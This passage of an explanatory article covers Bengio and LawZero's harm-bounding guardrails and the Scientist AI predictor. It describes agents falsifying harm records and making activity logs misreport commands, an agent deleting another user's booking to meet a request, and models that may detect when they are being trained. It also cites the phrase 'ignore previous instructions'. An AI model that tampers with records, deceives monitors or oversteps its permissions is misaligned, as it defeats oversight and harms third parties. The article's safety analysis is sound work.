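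$$P(H_t=1 \mid x_t, \tau^*, D_t) \le \max_{\tau \in K_\alpha} P(H_t=1 \mid x_t, \tau, D_t)$$

at every time and for every action. This bound doesn't require independent data, and it allows several theories to make the same predictions. But the true theory must still be on the list, and the developer has to guess its prior weight in order to choose $\alpha$.

### Three theories and one action

Suppose that three theories remain and that they disagree about a proposed action.

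| Theory | Weight | Probability of harm | Weight as a share of the total down to this row |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.01 | 1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The average probability of harm, counting each theory by its weight, is

$$0.6 \times 0.01 + 0.3 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.111.$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$, the guardrail drops theory C as too implausible, and its estimate is 0.05. With $\alpha = 0.05$, it keeps C, and the estimate rises to 0.9. A developer who halts when the expected loss is greater than the cost of halting would therefore halt at $\alpha = 0.2$ only if the loss were more than 20 times that cost, but at $\alpha = 0.05$ if it were more than 1.1 times the cost. If the developer used the average instead, the threshold would be 9 times the cost. The rule for independent data also selects C, which has the largest product (0.09), and gives an estimate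 of 0.9.

The "pessimistic" estimate of 0.05 is lower than the average, because the average still gives theory C a tenth of the weight. A high cut-off can therefore make the guardrail less cautious than simple averaging. It also weakens the guarantee. If the three theories began with equal weights, the proof guarantees that the bound would hold with a probability of nearly 85% for $\alpha = 0.05$, but only 40% for $\alpha = 0.2$.

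A developer who trusts the weights has good reason to use 0.111, since multiplying the upper bound of 0.9 by a very large loss would count the same caution twice. Bengio and colleagues avoid this by comparing the bound with a fixed limit on risk instead of multiplying it by the loss.

### The exploding bandit

They tested the idea on a simulated slot machine, or "bandit", with ten levers. Each lever has a random subset of ten possible features, and the agent can see which ones. A lever's average reward is the number of its features that appear on a hidden list, and individual rewards vary randomly around that average. The agent treats each of the 1,024 possible lists as a theory and gives them all equal weight at the start. Each pull also gives it evidence about the other levers.

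If a single reward exceeded a threshold, the machine exploded and the episode ended. The researchers set the threshold at about the average reward they expected from the best lever, so the most profitable levers were also the most dangerous. An episode lasted at most 25 pulls and ended early if the guardrail rejected every lever. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes with each of four guardrails, at several limits on the estimated chance of an explosion.

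| Guardrail | Explosions | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the true theory, which a real developer wouldn't know | Almost none at strict limits, many at a limit of 10% | Generally higher than with the average |
| Uses the weighted average | None at strict limits, many at looser ones | Generally lower than with the true theory |
| Picks the largest product of weight and harm | Few | Low |
| Uses the worst theory above the cut-off, $\alpha$ near 0 | Few | Low, because it rejects almost every lever |
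| The same, $\alpha$ in the middle | Similar to the average, sometimes more | Similar to the average, sometimes less |
| The same, $\alpha$ near 1 | Many | Higher, until early explosions reduce it |

The cautious guardrails prevented explosions mainly by keeping the agent from doing much. In the middle of the range, the cut-off rule had no clear advantage over averaging. The guarantee also applies only at the cautious end, because each theory starts with a weight of 1/1,024. For 95% confidence, $\alpha$ must be below about 0.00005, and above 0.001 the proof guarantees nothing.

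A loose limit was unsafe even with perfect knowledge of the risks. An agent that takes a 10% risk on each of 25 pulls has a $1 - 0.9^{25} \approx 93\%$ chance of an explosion. To keep the total risk below 5%, it would have to limit the risk of each pull to about 0.2%.

In a separate check, the researchers let an agent pull levers at random and compared the cut-off rule's estimates with the true risks. The rule overestimated the risk more often than the proof required. But with a large $\alpha$, it usually underestimated the risk of levers that had a 50% chance of exploding. Most of its overestimates were for safer levers, so a developer who looked only at how often the bound held would have trusted the rule too much.

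### When the record of harm is false

A guardrail that learns about harm from records can fail if an agent falsifies them. Suppose that under one theory $H$ equals 1 when harm happens, and under another it equals 1 when the records show harm. As long as the records are accurate, the two theories make the same predictions, so no amount of data can favour one over the other.

If the records ever fail, the data will favour the wrong theory, the one about records rather than real harm. Suppose the two theories start with equal weights, and a false "no harm" entry had a 1% chance under the theory about real harm but was certain under the theory about records. After that single entry, the theory about records has 99% of their combined weight. The guardrail would then mostly assess actions by what the records will show, much like a reporter that outputs what people would believe.

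The cut-off rule offers some protection before this happens. If $\alpha$ is small enough, both theories will very probably stay in $K_\alpha$ until the first failure. If the theory about real harm also counts tampering as harm, it will assign a high probability of harm to any action it predicts will corrupt the records. The guardrail uses the highest estimate, so it will block the action. In the vault, for instance, the guardrail could reject a plan to put a photograph in front of the camera even though the other theory predicted a perfect record.

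This works only if the theory about real harm can predict which actions amount to tampering, and a single successful act of tampering may be enough to weaken the protection. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, report that the OpenAI agents behind the Hugging Face attack had already found ways to make an activity log show a different command from the one they had run. About 7% of the agents that investigators examined had tried this on a small scale.

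### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

These bounds concern what the agent does and assume that the harm estimator is honest. Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in 2025 to build an estimator that has no reason to lie. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue for this estimator's design, which they call Scientist AI. Its central part is a predictor that estimates the probability that a given statement is true. They call it "disinterested" because its training gives it no stake in the effects of its predictions.

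Before training, an automated process would separate facts from claims. Direct measurements, the results of running code and proven statements count as facts. The process would record almost everything else as a claim made by a particular source at a particular time. In an example from Lu and Bengio, a company states that its product is safe. The data would record that the company said so, and the predictor would have to estimate whether the product is safe.

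To make the predictor answer that question, its training would include a part called the Explainer, which proposes explanations for each record. Whenever someone makes a claim, one of the explanations has to be that the claim is true. Bengio and colleagues expect facts to be good explanations because one fact can account for many people's statements, as well as for measurements. A user could then ask whether a statement is true, rather than whether people would say it.

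This only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. If everyone shares the same mistaken belief, that belief explains what they say better than the truth does. Bengio and colleagues accept that researchers need to test whether the predictor learns the difference, and that it might contain knowledge it can't express in words. They argue that their case for safety doesn't require a full solution.

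The other part of the design is "consequence-invariant" training, which never rewards a prediction for its effects. The predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and the developer can't choose between versions according to what happened after people used them. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger with a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose a World Cup match and then plays badly to make the prediction come true. A predictor whose score depended on the match could have a similar incentive. Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle avoids this by earning rewards only when nobody reads its answers. Scientist AI would not learn from the results of its answers during a training run, though the developer could add those results to the data for a later run.

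Under the formal definition, training has a preference about the future if swapping outcomes that were equally likely beforehand changes which predictor it favours. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a number that moves up or down by one at each step. It starts out equally likely to go either way, but predictions can influence its direction. A predictor that treats up and down symmetrically can't steer the number towards 5 from both sides, because it would have to pull equally towards −5. But it could still steer the number towards zero, which is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on whether a harmful outcome has equally likely alternatives.

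The predictor can still forecast the effects of its answers, and separate code would use those forecasts to decide what to release. Suppose that a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce a deadly toxin. In LawZero's example, the predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would, and a 30% chance that releasing this answer would lead to harm. The system therefore withholds the answer. More precisely, it compares the log-odds of harm with and without the answer:

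$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{release}}}{1-p_{\text{release}}} - \ln\frac{p_{\text{withhold}}}{1-p_{\text{withhold}}}.$$

If the risk without the answer were 1%, this increase would be about 3.7, which means the answer multiplies the odds of harm by 42. The system withholds any answer for which the increase reaches a set limit.

If several incompatible forecasts would each be self-fulfilling, the separate code would choose between them by an explicit rule that people can inspect, such as picking the one with the lowest risk of harm.

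### The chance of getting a dangerous predictor

Training might still produce a predictor that hides dangers, even if nothing rewards it for doing so. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it, with its guardrail, would raise the log-odds of a chosen harm by more than a fixed amount compared with withholding every answer. They then sort all possible predictors into bands by how far their answers are from those of an ideal reasoner with the same data. The probability that training has produced a dangerous predictor after $t$ steps satisfies

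$$\nu_t(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are random. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the most that training can multiply this share within a band. For example, if the share is at most one in a trillion and training multiplies it by at most 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a billion.

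They expect $R_{\text{shell}}$ to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. They imagine a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot that has to wrongly approve 100 messages to each of 100 users before the harm occurs. If 1% of the predictors in a band would make any one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be

$$0.01^{10{,}000} = 10^{-20{,}000}.$$

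Bengio and colleagues offer this figure only to give a sense of scale, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. But the argument is much less persuasive if the errors have a common cause. If a predictor failed to recognise one style of manipulation, that flaw could produce all 10,000 errors, and the share might be closer to 1%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous predictors could be much more common if the errors had little effect on the training score. They expect such a systematic flaw to create contradictions elsewhere, for instance between a statement and its paraphrase, which training would penalise.

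They expect $C_{\text{bad}}$ to be small because training contains no direct signal about consequences. Training could make dangerous predictors more common only if they happened to share some feature that it rewards. Nobody can calculate either number in practice. A developer could train many predictors and search for dangerous ones with similar scores. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

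A weaker result does not require $C_{\text{bad}}$ to be small. With enough computation, the predictor's answers approach those of the ideal reasoner, so the predictor will eventually be safe if the ideal reasoner's guardrail would be. This result does not cover the imperfect predictors that training produces before then.

### What the argument assumes and leaves out

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) acknowledges that the argument is not an absolute guarantee. Its main assumptions are:

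- At least one correct model of the world is among those the predictor considers.
- The data are informative, and nobody has chosen them, or the prior weights, to steer the predictor towards harm.
- The sorting of facts from claims works, and the predictor understands statements as people mean them.
- Training never favours a predictor because of its effects.
- Dangerous predictors are rare at every level of accuracy, and training does not make them much more common.
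- An ideal reasoner's guardrail would keep the total risk acceptable, even after many answers that each add a little.
- Withholding an answer is the safe choice.

The last assumption fails when halting could itself be a disaster. For example, patients could die if a hospital relied on the system to recognise poisonings and it stopped answering.

The argument covers only hidden goals in the predictor. It does not cover deliberate misuse, errors caused by too little data or computing power, attacks through cleverly worded questions, systems that combine several predictors, or agents that developers build around a predictor. It also measures danger by what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the data, so it gives no protection against a hazard that the data do not reveal. For example, a predictor trained on data with no evidence of some new poison could meet every condition and still approve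 a recipe for it.

Somebody also has to decide what counts as harm. Lu and Bengio describe an Australian man who asked an AI agent whether it could move him up a waiting list for a gym class. The agent found a flaw in the booking system and removed the person at the front of the queue, then couldn't restore the booking. A guardrail that checked only for injuries or large financial losses would have allowed the agent to do this.

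### Criticisms and replies

Both the 2024 bounds and the newer argument depend on the true theory being among those considered. If it isn't, the weights may concentrate on the theories that best predict the data, and those could still be wrong about a rare disaster. Bengio and colleagues reply that their theories can use natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length, which should be enough to express every known scientific model.

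But a longer list makes the guardrail more cautious. Their prior gives exponentially less weight to longer theories. If the weight halves with each extra bit, a true theory of only 100 bits, about a dozen typed characters, starts with a weight of about $8 \times 10^{-31}$. For 95% confidence, the cut-off in the 2024 bound would have to be below $4 \times 10^{-32}$, so the guardrail would have to include theories with almost no support. A realistic theory would be far longer. Bengio and colleagues suggested in 2024 that bounds based on partial theories, like the stories people tell about what could go wrong, might remove the need for one complete model, but they left this as an open problem.

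The computation is also hard. A computer can check all 1,024 theories of the slot machine, but it can't check every theory of the world. Bengio and colleagues propose training a neural network to estimate the weights quickly, but they admit that finding the theories above the cut-off is much harder than estimating weights. The proofs also apply to exact weights rather than a network's estimates.

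The agent might be too cautious even with perfect computation, because a theory can fit any amount of past data and still predict that the next new action will be a disaster. The 2024 proposal suggests letting the agent learn from a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour. This could make familiar actions available again, but would help less with a new drug or an experiment that no mentor has tried.

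*No Perfect Guardrail &amp; No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves a more general limit for language models that can produce any finite text. If no algorithm can decide whether a text breaks a rule, a guardrail that blocks every forbidden text must also block infinitely many permissible ones. These could still be a tiny share of the texts people want, and the proof doesn't show how often a guardrail would make mistakes in practice. Some rules are also simple enough to enforce exactly.

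An agent that proposes many actions may also find one whose danger the guardrail underestimates. In theory, the 2024 bound for dependent data prevents this. When the bound holds, it covers every action at once, so the agent can't find an action riskier than the bound, however long it searches. But a neural network that only approximates the bound lacks this guarantee, and Bengio and colleagues list this among their unsolved problems.

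Existing guardrails show that learned judges can be fragile. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) tested five guardrails that use language models and found that adding a single harmless, irrelevant document could change their verdicts. These guardrails were not built like Scientist AI, so the result is a warning about learned estimators in general. Bengio and colleagues expect their design to resist some attacks because it would treat an instruction such as "ignore previous instructions" as just something somebody wrote, but they haven't yet shown this in an experiment.

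Lu and Bengio would combine the predictor with other controls. If an agent proposed a software patch, the predictor would estimate how likely the patch was to fix the fault, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. Other controls would limit the agent's permissions, check its target independently and copy its activity to a monitor that the agent couldn't reach. These could catch some of the predictor's mistakes, provided they didn't fail in the same cases.

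### What exists by late 2026

The slot machine is still the main experimental test of the harm bounds. The 2026 argument includes no experiment, and it specifies what the process for separating facts from claims must achieve but doesn't provide a finished algorithm. In late November, LawZero's research list contained overviews of Scientist AI and an experiment on existing language models, but no results from a trained predictor. In the experiment, models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activations. Developers sometimes cause similar disturbances during training, so a model might use them to work out that it is being trained.

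LawZero had roughly 40 staff in July, according to *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026). Its immediate goal was to build a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models, and it had not decided what its final product would be. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported in November that LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

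The safety argument may not apply to those products, because it assumes developers train the predictor from scratch on the sorted data. Adapting an existing language model would be quicker, and Bengio and colleagues think it could provide evidence that their method makes a model safer and its reasoning more accurate. But such a model would already have learned to imitate human writing, including the goals and deceptions that the sorting is meant to keep out.
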